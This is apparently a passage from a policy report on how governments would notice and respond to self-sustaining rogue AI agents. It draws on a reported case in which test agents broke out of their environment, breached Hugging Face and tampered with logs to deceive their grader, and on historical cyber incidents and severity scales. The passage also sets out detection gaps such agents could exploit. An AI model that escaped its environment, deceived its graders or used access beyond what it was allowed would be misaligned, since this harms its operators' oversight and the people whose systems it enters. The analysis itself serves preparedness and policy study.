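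The agents also had less reason to hide from cloud companies and investigators than a self-sustaining population would. They disguised some of their traffic, but their large organized effort at concealment, which included tampering with the logs of their own actions, was aimed at the scorer that would grade their test. OpenAI notes that the models were "highly explicit" about such deception in their written reasoning, which OpenAI's staff could read. Nobody outside a self-sustaining population would necessarily have access to its reasoning.

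Some evidence points toward faster recognition. Hugging Face identified an AI agent without help from the agents' owner. Wiedermann-Moeller, who worked at neither company, found the May probing. Tom Hegel, a researcher at SentinelOne, said the probing matched the known behavior of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". Investigators could make that comparison only because of the July disclosures. Within two months of those disclosures, outsiders had found activity at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German wiki. The first confirmed case of a self-sustaining population could prompt a similar search for older traces.

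OpenAI's staff also had an innocent explanation for the scanning, because they had asked the agents to hack. A bank or a cloud company that saw the same scanning would have no such test to explain it and would probably treat it as hostile at once. But it might blame a human criminal, in which case it would defend itself sooner without recognizing the AI agents any sooner.

The table's most serious limitation is that it can include only incidents that people have discovered. Suppose that incidents begin at a steady rate over five months, and that each has a constant daily chance of being recognized, with an average lag of 12 months. By the end of the five months, people would have recognized only 18% of the incidents. The average lag among those would be 1.6 months, less than a seventh of the true average, because incidents that take a year to recognize couldn't yet be counted.

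The numbers are invented, but the bias applies to any count taken within months of the first cases. In the main case, OpenAI also limited the scope of the outside investigation to 7–13 July, which left out everything that happened in May and June (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). So the observed lags of a few days to a few months are probably closer to the low end of the range for a self-sustaining population than to the middle. Five days is a reasonable guess for agents that attack an AI company at full speed. For agents that quietly use other people's accounts and take little, the four-month lag for the May probing is a better starting point, though it may also be too low because it comes from a case that somebody found.

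### What governments did once they knew

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before its source was known. Both companies say their own staff stopped the agents. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, and OpenAI began closing down the tests on 19 July.

OpenAI reported that all work involving the family of research models had been shut down by 23 July. It then found another version of the model still in light use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the first alert. OpenAI had overlooked this version despite having full legal and technical control of its computers. An agency that had to find copies on rented machines in several countries would have a much harder job.

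The official response that followed targeted OpenAI. In the week of 24 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. By mid-September, eight weeks after the announcement, 15 states had made such requests, according to 凤凰网.

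The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on 3 August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction under the same law. The comparison is weaker on intent, because Robert Morris released his program deliberately, while OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to leave the test environment.

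Schneier also thought that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". If he is right, officials prioritize AI incidents partly by who they think is behind them. Investigators who saw skilled agents with no known owner might therefore suspect a foreign government and escalate the case. A self-sustaining population could get attention this way, although investigators would be looking for spies rather than agents acting on their own.

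The subpoena came five weeks after the disclosure, which looks slow for a national-security threat. OpenAI's agents were already off by then, so officials were collecting evidence about a past event and had less reason to hurry than if the agents had still been running. For agents without an operator, officials could have sent subpoenas and orders to preserve documents only to cloud companies, payment services and other firms that had unknowingly done business with the agents.

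## How agencies decide which cases to work on

Police and security agencies receive more reports than they can investigate, so a case about unattended agents would compete with every other case for the same staff. Suppose a population of agents has committed 5,000 frauds in 40 countries, with an average loss of $2,000, and has not disrupted any critical service. If the victims are spread evenly, each country has 125 victims and $250,000 in losses, out of a worldwide total of $10 million.

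The size of the loss often decides whether anyone opens a case. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, US prosecutors can bring the more serious charge for some offenses only if losses reach $5,000 within a year. An average victim in the example lost less than half that. Prosecutors can add up losses from a related course of conduct, so three victims would be enough to reach the threshold, but someone would first have to show that the same agents defrauded all three.

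Investigators also consider whether they are likely to catch anyone. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that about three in every 1,000 cybercrimes reported to the FBI led to enforcement action against the attacker. A police force with 125 small frauds and no suspect in the country has little reason to expect a higher rate. If the records it needs are abroad, it usually has to request them through the other country's government, which can take months. When a case is spread across forty countries, police in each one might have to make these requests for their own small part of it.

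The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, supports only a minority of the cases reported to it. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks and found that 337 of them, or 18%, needed its support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It rated 80 as nationally significant. For the year before, Infosecurity Magazine gives 1,727 reports, 429 supported cases and 204 nationally significant ones. Between the two years, reports rose by 6% while supported cases fell by 21%. The fall may simply mean that fewer attacks were severe.

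### The US severity scale

Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in 2016, introduced a scale from 0 to 5 for cyber incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, uses the scale to set priorities. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* define most levels by the likely effect on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. The last column of the table is a judgment about the invented population.

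| Level | Definition | The 5,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to critical services on a wide scale, to stable government or to lives | No |
| 4, Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on these interests, apart from public confidence | No |
| 3, High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact | Only if news of the agents shook public confidence |
| 2, Medium | May have an impact | Arguable, if analysts link the frauds |
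| 1, Low | Unlikely to have an impact | The likeliest rating for a linked case |
| 0, Baseline | Highly unlikely to have an impact, or unsubstantiated | Each fraud on its own |

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, applies the national plan only to incidents rated level 2 or higher. At level 3 and above, an incident counts as "significant", and agencies may set up a joint group to run the response. The draft also allows officials to rate related incidents as a group, which could give the 5,000 frauds a higher rating if someone had linked them.

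Some of the frauds might not count as cyber incidents. The directive's definition covers events that endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers or the information on them. If an agent breaks into a mailbox to send a fake invoice, the break-in meets this definition, but running an online shop that never sends the goods may not, because it doesn't compromise anyone's computer.

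To rate an incident, CISA scores eight attributes. They include the effect on the victim's services, the information lost, the effort needed to recover and the type of actor involved. The Cyber Policy Portal describes the result as a weighted average between 0 and 100:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

Each r is the score for one attribute, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Finding that unattended AI agents were responsible would directly change only the score for the type of actor. If all eight weights were equal, raising that score from its minimum to its maximum would add only 12.5 points.

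None of the eight attributes measures how fast the attacker is spreading. CISA defines "potential impact" as the national effect of a total loss of service from the victim, so a packaging supplier would score low on this attribute no matter how many copies of the agents existed.

Officials can depart from the number. Under the draft plan, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, which the White House coordinates, decide an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they can't agree. They consider threat intelligence and the geopolitical situation as well as the damage. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a University of Maryland policy brief, criticized the directive for providing no standard method of ranking incidents. The lack of a standard method could be useful for unattended agents, since officials who feared that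 the population would grow could give it a higher severity rating than its damage so far would justify.

### The UK and EU categories

NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out six categories, in which 1 is the most serious.

| Category | Definition | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers, with NCSC coordinating the technical work |
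| 2, Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large proportion of the population | NCSC |
| 3, Significant | Serious impact on a large organization or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4, Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organization, or considerable risk to a large one or local government | NCSC, the National Crime Agency or a regional police unit |
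| 5, Moderate | Attack on a small organization, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Regional or local police |
| 6, Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organization | Local police |

The attacks on the 125 British victims would mostly fall into categories 5 and 6. The category definitions rate an attack by its victim and, unlike the American draft, do not mention groups of related incidents. NCSC calls the system flexible, so its staff could probably rate a group of linked attacks higher. But 125 small frauds would not come close to seriously affecting the economy or a large proportion of the population.

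The NCSC typically passes cases in categories 4 to 6 to the National Crime Agency, which assigns a regional unit or local force to lead any criminal investigation, according to the Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC*. The British part of the case would therefore probably go to detectives with no particular reason to think about AI.

Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, an incident is "large-scale" if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. The invented frauds would affect at least two member states, but their impact on each would be too small to count as significant.

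### Which body could own the case

Several bodies could take on part of the work.

| Body | Main task | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| FBI (US) | Investigates cybercrime and pursues attackers | Its criminal cases need a person to charge |
| CISA (US) | Helps victims protect and restore their systems | It cannot make arrests or seize servers |
| NSA and Cyber Command (US) | Foreign intelligence and military cyber operations | Ordinary fraud at home is outside their main work |
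| Commerce Department's AI center (US) | Standards and testing for advanced AI | It has no police powers |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinates federal policy on AI | Other agencies would have to do the work |
| NCSC (UK) | Technical help in serious attacks | It passes smaller cases to the police |
| National Crime Agency and police (UK) | Criminal investigations | They also look for a person to charge |
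| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests and studies AI models | It has no enforcement powers |
| Europol (EU) | Supports national police forces | Its officers cannot make arrests |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Helps member states prepare for and coordinate on incidents | It does not pursue attackers |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervises providers of general-purpose AI models | No provider may be in control of the agents |

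In the United States, the case would most naturally go to the FBI, because the draft response plan makes it and the Justice Department responsible for pursuing attackers. The FBI can sometimes act without a suspect by seizing servers under a court order. The NSA might join if investigators suspected a foreign government, but it could lose interest if the evidence then pointed to no government.

CISA would help the victims, though with a much smaller staff than before. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that lawmakers at a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026 heard that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. That is a loss of about a third. Six days later, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add over 400 more. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy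 Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that the White House did not say how this would affect total staffing.

The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would eliminate about 867 CISA positions. Recruitment is also slow, with about 250 prospective employees waiting for security clearances in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In August, House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to examine how staffing cuts had affected CISA's capacity, saying that little was known about the effects (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

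The closest thing US agencies have to a category for rogue agents is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use for AI. The document defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise limits imposed by their operator. Its examples include unauthorized financial transactions, so the definition covers some acts that don't endanger any computer. But the practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test agents, and the agencies left severity scores for future work.

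The definition is also hard to apply to agents without an operator, because it depends on how their actions compare with an operator's rules. An escape from a developer would clearly be a control incident, but it is less clear whether a fraud committed a year later by a distant copy would also be one.

The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an operator or an adversary directed, a condition that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the "critical qualifier". If a criminal told agents to commit fraud and then abandoned them, their later frauds would arguably not be control incidents, even though nobody could stop the agents any longer.

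*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA's alert of 30 November, like the FBI's earlier one about ARTEX, presents attack agents as tools that let "cyber threat actors" work faster and reach more targets. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is planning further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. That guidance may close some of these gaps.

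The Super Intelligence Force seems like the obvious body to handle rogue AI agents. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump named Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in AI. It is also expected to examine how organizations report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

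Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the Force as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator. The Force could decide which agency should take a case about unattended agents, and could use its access to the president to get that agency to act quickly. Clayton's office also leads intelligence support during cyber incidents, so he could hear of such a case that way. But a set of frauds at level 1 would probably not reach him through the national response plan.

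### Why an agency or a company might hold back

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of American government agencies, argued that work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them. Police can count arrests and convictions, but a detective who does the difficult work of proving that nobody is running a group of AI agents has nobody to charge. The incentive to avoid such cases would be weaker in a unit whose managers also counted seized servers and blocked payments.

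Wilson also argued that agency heads often value autonomy more than growth and resist tasks that could damage the agency's reputation. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years, partly because he feared it would corrupt his agents. An obscure and unfunded task such as tracing ownerless AI agents could meet similar resistance.

Once the task became prominent, agencies might compete for it instead. The NSA and the Commerce Department each have a center with "Super Intelligence" in its name, and the Force includes officials from intelligence, defense and consumer protection. If several agencies wanted the case, at least one would be more likely to take it, but they could lose time arguing over who should lead.

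Companies also have reasons not to disclose intrusions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Issues Directive on Cyber Attacks*, a report on the 2016 directive, attributed the failure of earlier efforts in Congress largely to the reluctance of industry, banks and utilities to share information about intrusions. To overcome this reluctance, NCSC assures victims that its advice is confidential, that it is not a regulator and that freedom-of-information requests do not apply to the information it holds.

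Such assurances may persuade a company that fears bad publicity, but not one that sees no benefit in reporting a $2,000 loss. The FBI's Countershift program, which its director promoted on 1 December, aims to streamline reporting, Zurier notes. That could encourage companies to report small losses, but a cloud company that had rented servers to unattended agents for a year would still have to worry that the agents' victims would blame it.

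Developers may be slow to say that an agent is theirs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company executive, lists long delays. Anthropic said that a fabricated tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there.

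These delays don't show that the companies concealed anything, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI's disclosure in July led to a subpoena and demands to preserve documents, so a developer that only suspects its own agents has a reason to wait until it is sure. Outside investigators would lose time while it waited.

### How sure an office has to be

These incentives affect how much evidence an office wants before it escalates a case. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the office escalates, its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is pM. Escalation is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

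p > F / (F + M).

The rule optimistically assumes that escalating a real threat prevents all the harm a miss would cause. Suppose a miss is 99 times as harmful to society as a false alarm, so F = 1 and M = 99. Society should then want escalation at any probability above 1%. An office that bears little of the harm might treat a miss as only three times as bad as a false alarm, so F = 1 and M = 3, which gives it a threshold of 25%.

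When there is a 1% to 25% chance that a threat is real, an office acting in its own interest ignores cases that society would want it to escalate. Many plausible cases would fall in this range. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the cautious estimate gave a 9% chance that the agents had no operator. If we treat that as the chance of a real threat, society's expected loss is 8.9 if the office ignores the case and 0.9 if it escalates. The office's own expected loss is 0.27 if it ignores the case and 0.91 if it escalates.

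A case that starts with local police may also have to pass through several offices. If they all see the same evidence, the office with the highest threshold can stop the case.

The 1% threshold may be too low in practice. Of 100 cases with a 1% chance of being real, about 99 would be false alarms, and investigators would have to set aside other crimes to work on them. If a staff shortage raised F from 1 to 4, society's threshold would rise to 3.9% and the office's to 57%.

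An easy check has the opposite effect. Suppose an office could settle the question by asking an inference provider to review one account, and the burden of asking were 0.1. Even with M = 3, asking would be better than doing nothing at any probability above 3.3%.

Political attention to AI in 2026 has probably made a miss more damaging for officials. Senator Elissa Slotkin questioned Trump's nominee to lead CISA about AI-driven threats, state officials pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the president put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. An official who dismissed the first real case of unattended agents could expect to answer for it in public. If that pressure raised the office's M from 3 to 19, its threshold would fall from 25% to 5%, and the office would escalate the 9% case.

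The same attention can make false alarms more damaging. An official who wrongly announced that rogue agents were at large could cause a panic, or embarrass an administration that wants to keep its lead in AI and has resisted heavy regulation. If F and M both rose fivefold, the threshold would stay at 25%, because it depends only on their ratio. M has probably risen more than F, since officials can pass on a suspicion privately, but a missed threat becomes public once it does enough harm.

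So an official who already suspected unattended agents would probably escalate sooner in late 2026 than a year earlier. But a local detective handling one of the 125 British frauds has no reason to estimate p, because nothing in the victim's report suggests an AI agent. A higher M makes no difference to how the detective treats the case until someone links that fraud to the others.

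## What moved earlier cyber threats from crime to national security

Several cyber threats that governments now treat as national security threats first came to their attention as small crimes, much like the 125 British frauds. A few others caused alarm within days. This section uses six cases drawn from the two groups, plus one for comparison, as a rough test of what made the difference.

| Case | First noticed | First label | What changed the label | How long it took | What followed |
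|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley intrusion, 1986 | A 75-cent accounting error | Student prank | New laws and signs of espionage | About a year | FBI and German police investigations, then arrests |
| Ransomware | Locked files at single companies | Ordinary crime | The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021 | Years, then about four weeks | Central tracking of every case |
| North Korean IT workers | Suspicious new employees | Hiring fraud | The link to North Korea's government | Years | Joint warnings and prosecutions |
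| Southeast Asian scam compounds | Victims' lost savings | Investment fraud | Large losses and links to foreign crime groups | About five years | A US strike force |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Break-ins at military computers | Possible Iraqi attack | A trace to three teenagers | About three weeks | A national center at the FBI |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | Very fast spread | Dangerous worm | Nothing | About 12 weeks to a public joint response | A large volunteer effort |
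| Business email compromise (control) | A missing payment | Fraud | Nothing so far | – | A team that tries to freeze payments |

The six cases are a small, non-random sample. They are well documented, mostly American, and all eventually got a substantial response. Histories of the subject have the same bias. The National Security Archive (2019) publishes documents collected for *A Fierce Domain*, a book about cyber "wake-up calls" between 1986 and 2012. Such a book would leave out threats that never caused alarm. Business email compromise, the fake-invoice fraud, is the control because it costs billions of dollars a year but has not produced a comparable response.

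### The Berkeley intrusion

In August 1986, the accounts of a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were off by 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed the computer, discovered that an intruder had been using it. In C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), an interview about his book on the case, Stoll recalled that he called the FBI in Oakland and an agent asked how much money he had lost, then replied, "Seventy five cents? Go away kid."

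*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an intruder who attacked about 450 computers over ten months, most of them at military and defense contractor sites, and entered more than 30. The FBI advised Stoll's laboratory to change the password, which would have protected the laboratory and ended the case. Instead, the laboratory left its system open and printed everything the intruder typed. Only five of the sites he tried contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. Several military bases had detected intruders coming in over telephone lines but had not traced the calls.

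The laboratory's staff first suspected a student at the nearby University of California. The intruder sometimes used German passwords, and network delays suggested he was overseas, which baffled people who thought he was on campus.

Stoll found police agencies "relatively uninterested" until someone could put a figure on the loss. He eventually estimated the intruder's liability under California law at more than $100,000. That figure included the cost of tracking the intruder, so part of the loss police wanted to see existed only because someone had already investigated.

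During the case, new criminal laws also gave the FBI firmer grounds for prosecution, and Stoll says the bureau became much more interested as they took effect. Evidence of espionage appeared too. The laboratory had planted invented files about missile defense, which kept the intruder connected long enough for technicians to complete the trace to Germany. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary named in the files and asked for classified information. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reports that in March 1989 West Germany announced the arrests of three hackers accused of selling military passwords to the Soviets.

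It's hard to say how much each of these changes mattered, because they came close together. The case also depended on a laboratory willing to spend months on a 75-cent accounting discrepancy. Stoll told C-SPAN that the CIA was interested but "won't give us a nickel", and the laboratory was constantly tempted to give up.

### Ransomware and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Ransomware comes closest to a clean before-and-after comparison. For years, prosecutors mostly handled it as a crime against one victim at a time. In May 2021, an attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel supply to the US East Coast. On 3 June, the deputy attorney general sent new rules to all federal prosecutors. Those rules, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance Regarding Investigations and Cases Related to Ransomware and Digital Extortion* (2021), cite the Colonial attack in their first sentence.

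Under the new rules, prosecutors had to tell a central office in Washington about every ransomware attack they learned of in their district, even if they had no open case. They also had to file an urgent report if an attack was an emergency, a major development in a case, or likely to attract national media or congressional attention. John Carlin, a senior department official, said in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that by tracking every case, the department could find the connections between attackers and "disrupt the whole chain".

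A Justice Department official told Reuters that the department would give ransomware a similar priority to terrorism. Axios' *DOJ to treat ransomware attacks with similar priority as terrorism* (2021) describes this more narrowly as using similar protocols to coordinate investigations. The department's memo does not mention terrorism, and it changes reporting and coordination rather than budgets. It also covers botnets and other services that ransomware gangs often use. Some botnets have therefore formally had a high priority since 2021, which weakens the botnet argument's claim that defenders neglect them.

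The shutdown may have sped up a change that had already begun. The department had launched a ransomware task force in April, before the Colonial attack, and Axios counted at least two significant attacks on major US businesses in roughly a month. Still, the rules came within about four weeks of the shutdown, after many smaller attacks over several years had not led to them.

The rules also helped investigators with later, smaller cases, because one large attack had created a category that covered any ransomware attack. Prosecutors can easily identify these attacks because the attacker leaves a ransom demand. A conspicuous incident involving AI agents without an operator could create a similar category, but someone would still have to recognize that such agents had committed a small fraud.

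### North Korean workers and scam compounds

An employer who discovers a North Korean IT worker on staff sees a hiring fraud, often by someone who did the job. US agencies were concerned that the wages helped pay for North Korea's weapons programs, and in May 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI jointly warned employers about this. The Justice Department's National Security Division and the FBI later started a joint effort against people in the United States who helped the workers, for example by hosting their laptops.

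Agencies that already knew about the government behind the scheme labeled it a national-security threat, and no employer had to suffer a large loss first. The agencies then applied the label to cases that would have looked minor on their own.

No comparable government backed the scam compounds, sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run online frauds, especially fake cryptocurrency investments. On 12 November 2025, the Justice Department announced a Scam Center Strike Force against them. The Record's *US announces ‘strike force’ to counter Southeast Asian cyber scams* reports that the compounds had stolen billions from Americans over the previous five years. Bloomberg Government's *US ‘Strike Force’ to Combat Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that losses had reached an estimated $10 billion a year by then, and that fraud can bring in nearly half of GDP in some areas.

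The Scam Center Strike Force combines prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service, and works with the State Department. It targets Chinese criminal organizations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*, and the government imposed sanctions on an armed group in Myanmar at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force* page lists $1.08 billion as restrained. Prosecutors still lead the work, so this is more an example of a crime being given high priority than of one being handed over to national-security agencies.

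IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) also describes a "Disruption Week" in which companies helped by voluntarily interrupting millions of social media, email and internet accounts that the scam networks used. A similar sweep could interrupt rogue agents' accounts without anyone learning that agents ran them.

### The early alarm over Solar Sunrise

Solar Sunrise was a series of break-ins at US military computers in February 1998. Investigators soon knew of at least 11 compromised systems, all unclassified. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Some of the intruders' traffic passed through a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq.

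Kozaryn (1998) reported in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that officials had to decide quickly whether they faced routine hackers or an Iraqi attack. In an internal memo, the FBI (1998) attributed the military's concern to the scale and timing of the break-ins and noted that the investigation was secret from its early stages. After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who had guided them.

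The Berkeley intruder had also entered unclassified military computers, and had entered more of them over a much longer period than in the 1998 case. In 1998 the military noticed the break-ins and suspected a hostile state, while in 1986 an astronomer reported the intrusion after losing 75 cents. Laws and institutions changed in the twelve years between the two cases, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of suspecting a state. It does suggest that who reports an intrusion, and when, can matter as much as what the intruder does.

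Officials remained interested in Solar Sunrise after the correction. If teenagers could do this, officials had reason to worry about what a skilled enemy could do. In May 1998, a presidential directive formally authorized the National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI. By October 1999, the center had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies.

Solar Sunrise was only part of the reason the center was created. Eligible Receiver, a government exercise in 1997, had already exposed similar weaknesses. The center's first director, Michael Vatis, told the National Security Archive (2023) that the FBI and the Justice Department set it up in February 1998, during the break-ins.

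### The early alarm over Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, reports that for most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to enter a monitoring network run by the research institute SRI. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour.

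Nobody knew what the Conficker worm was for. The first version made infected machines check 250 web domains a day for instructions, and its unknown author released new versions to counter the defenders' moves. Some researchers feared an attack on the internet itself. Another researcher told the Rendon Group that other malware was doing far more tangible damage at the time, and that Conficker was a threat because of what it could do.

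Specialists were unusually well prepared for Conficker. In October, during a meeting of an international task force on botnets, Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness the worm would exploit, and the people there agreed to watch for attacks on that weakness. Researchers could also take the worm's code apart and work out in advance which domains it would contact.

A volunteer group of companies, universities and domain registries then blocked those domains before the author could use them. A new version later increased the daily list to 50,000 domains. The group had less than three weeks to organize help in more than 100 countries, and most national registries cooperated.

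Route Fifty (2011) lists the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security among the Conficker Working Group's more than 30 members. But the Rendon Group found that the government's coordination with the working group was limited and contributed little. In May 2009, President Obama criticized the "disorganized response to Conficker". The worm alarmed specialists enough to prompt a very large private effort, but national-security agencies did not mobilize on a comparable scale.

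The botnet's only known use was to spread spam software and fake antivirus programs for about a month. The volunteers largely kept the author from regaining control, but a year after the first infections, between 5 million and 13 million computers still carried the early versions. Attention had faded well before then. The media had warned of danger on 1 April 2009, when the new version would start looking for instructions, but nothing happened. By May, the group's mailing lists were much quieter, and some national registries later said they would stop helping to block the newer version.

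### Billions of dollars without a comparable response

Victims reported almost $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise to the FBI in 2025, according to CyberScoop, and $32.3 million from ransomware. The business email compromise losses were about 94 times as large. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center ranks business email compromise second among all crime types by losses, while ransomware is not in the top ten. Dividing the losses by the FBI's complaint counts gives an average reported loss of about $123,000 for business email compromise and $9,000 for ransomware.

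The true gap is smaller because reported ransomware losses are too low, as Security Point Break (2026) points out. A factory that stops for a week can lose much more than the ransom. Better enforcement could also have reduced the 2025 ransomware losses, since the Justice Department had changed its rules four years earlier. But the gap existed before that change. In 2020, IC3 reported losses of about $1.8 billion from business email compromise and $29 million from ransomware.

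Billions of dollars in losses did not lead to a similar response, partly because the losses come separately, in nearly 25,000 complaints in 2025. The victim loses money, but its customers can still buy fuel. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team also offers a partial remedy, so officials can point to a response that suits the crime without treating it as an attack on the country.

The scam compounds also caused private losses, one victim at a time, but they eventually prompted the creation of a strike force. They caused about three times the losses of business email compromise, which could mean that losses matter above some very high level. However, the compounds also had known locations, organized groups to prosecute and an armed group to sanction, while business email compromise offers fewer such targets.

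### Which features predict escalation

The table shows which features each threat had, or seemed to have, before the main response.

| Case | Visible interruption of a service | Link to a state | Military or critical systems | Unexplained self-spreading | Very large reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley intrusion | No | Suspected late | Yes | No | No |
| Ransomware in 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
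| North Korean IT workers | No | Yes | Mostly no | No | No |
| Scam compounds | No | No, but an armed group | No | No | Yes |
| Solar Sunrise | No | Suspected early, wrongly | Yes | No | No |
| Conficker | Little | Speculation only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Business email compromise | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Five of the six escalated cases involved a real or suspected state, or military or critical systems. Business email compromise, the control, involved neither, but this pattern is weak evidence because there is only one control. If the five cases with either feature were distributed at random among the seven, the control would lack both features 29% of the time. The same calculation for state links alone gives a 57% chance that the control would lack one.

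Changes within a case are more informative. Suspicion that a state was responsible brought Solar Sunrise high-level attention within days, and the ransomware rules came about four weeks after fuel supplies were interrupted. Only one case involved such an interruption, so escalation doesn't require one, but an interruption seems to lead to escalation quickly.

The evidence on self-spreading is harder to interpret. Srizbi, another botnet, was sending much of the world's spam in late 2008. The security company FireEye and its partners registered the domains that Srizbi's authors needed to regain control, but FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the authors regained control after about two weeks. A few months later, specialists used the same method against Conficker with far more support. Conficker's fast, unexplained spread probably helped attract that support, but the specialists had also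 learned from the failure against Srizbi.

Total losses appear to be the worst predictor, and the threats with the smallest losses even seem to have received attention fastest. The choice of cases could explain part of this pattern. If 100 of 1,000 threats caused large losses and 100 had alarming features, with no connection between the two, 10 would have both. People who remembered only threats with at least one of these properties would remember 190. All 90 of the remembered threats with small losses would be alarming, but only 10 of the 100 with large losses would be. Small losses would therefore seem to go with alarming features, even though the two are unrelated across all 1,000 threats.

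The table leaves out prior warning, which both early cases had. The Eligible Receiver exercise came before Solar Sunrise, and the Microsoft patch came before Conficker. The FBI's Oakland office had no such warning before Stoll called. This supports the view that attention to AI in late 2026 is too high for officials to ignore a recognized case. Under the 2021 rules, likely media or congressional attention was itself a reason for an urgent report on a ransomware attack. A credible report of AI agents with no operator would attract attention from both the media and Congress.

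### What an agent population would show early and late

A self-sustaining agent population would spread itself from the start, but people might not notice. Conficker spread by trying to enter other computers, including ones that researchers had set up to catch it. Agents that seized household devices would spread in a similar way, but agents that rented servers would spread less conspicuously.

Officials could also suspect a state early, even if wrongly, particularly during an international crisis. Solar Sunrise suggests that such a mistake could prompt a quick investigation, and that investigators might stay interested after learning they were wrong. But in that case they found the people responsible. If investigators of rogue AI agents found only rented servers, they might conclude that a state's spies were responsible and had hidden well.

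A population that kept breaking into weakly protected machines would eventually reach a critical one by accident. The Berkeley intruder tried not to damage anything, but he entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment, and Stoll thought a patient might have been severely injured if nobody had caught him. If, hypothetically, one in 500 vulnerable machines belonged to a hospital or utility, agents that entered 500 machines at random would have a 63% chance of reaching at least one of them. After 1,500 machines, the chance would be 95%. However, agents could be inside such a machine without anyone noticing.

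A visible interruption would probably come later, if at all, because agents that depend on other people's computers have a reason to keep them working. They could still cause an outage by mistake, as OpenAI's agents did when they overloaded the company's package server, and clumsy agents could do this while their population was still small.

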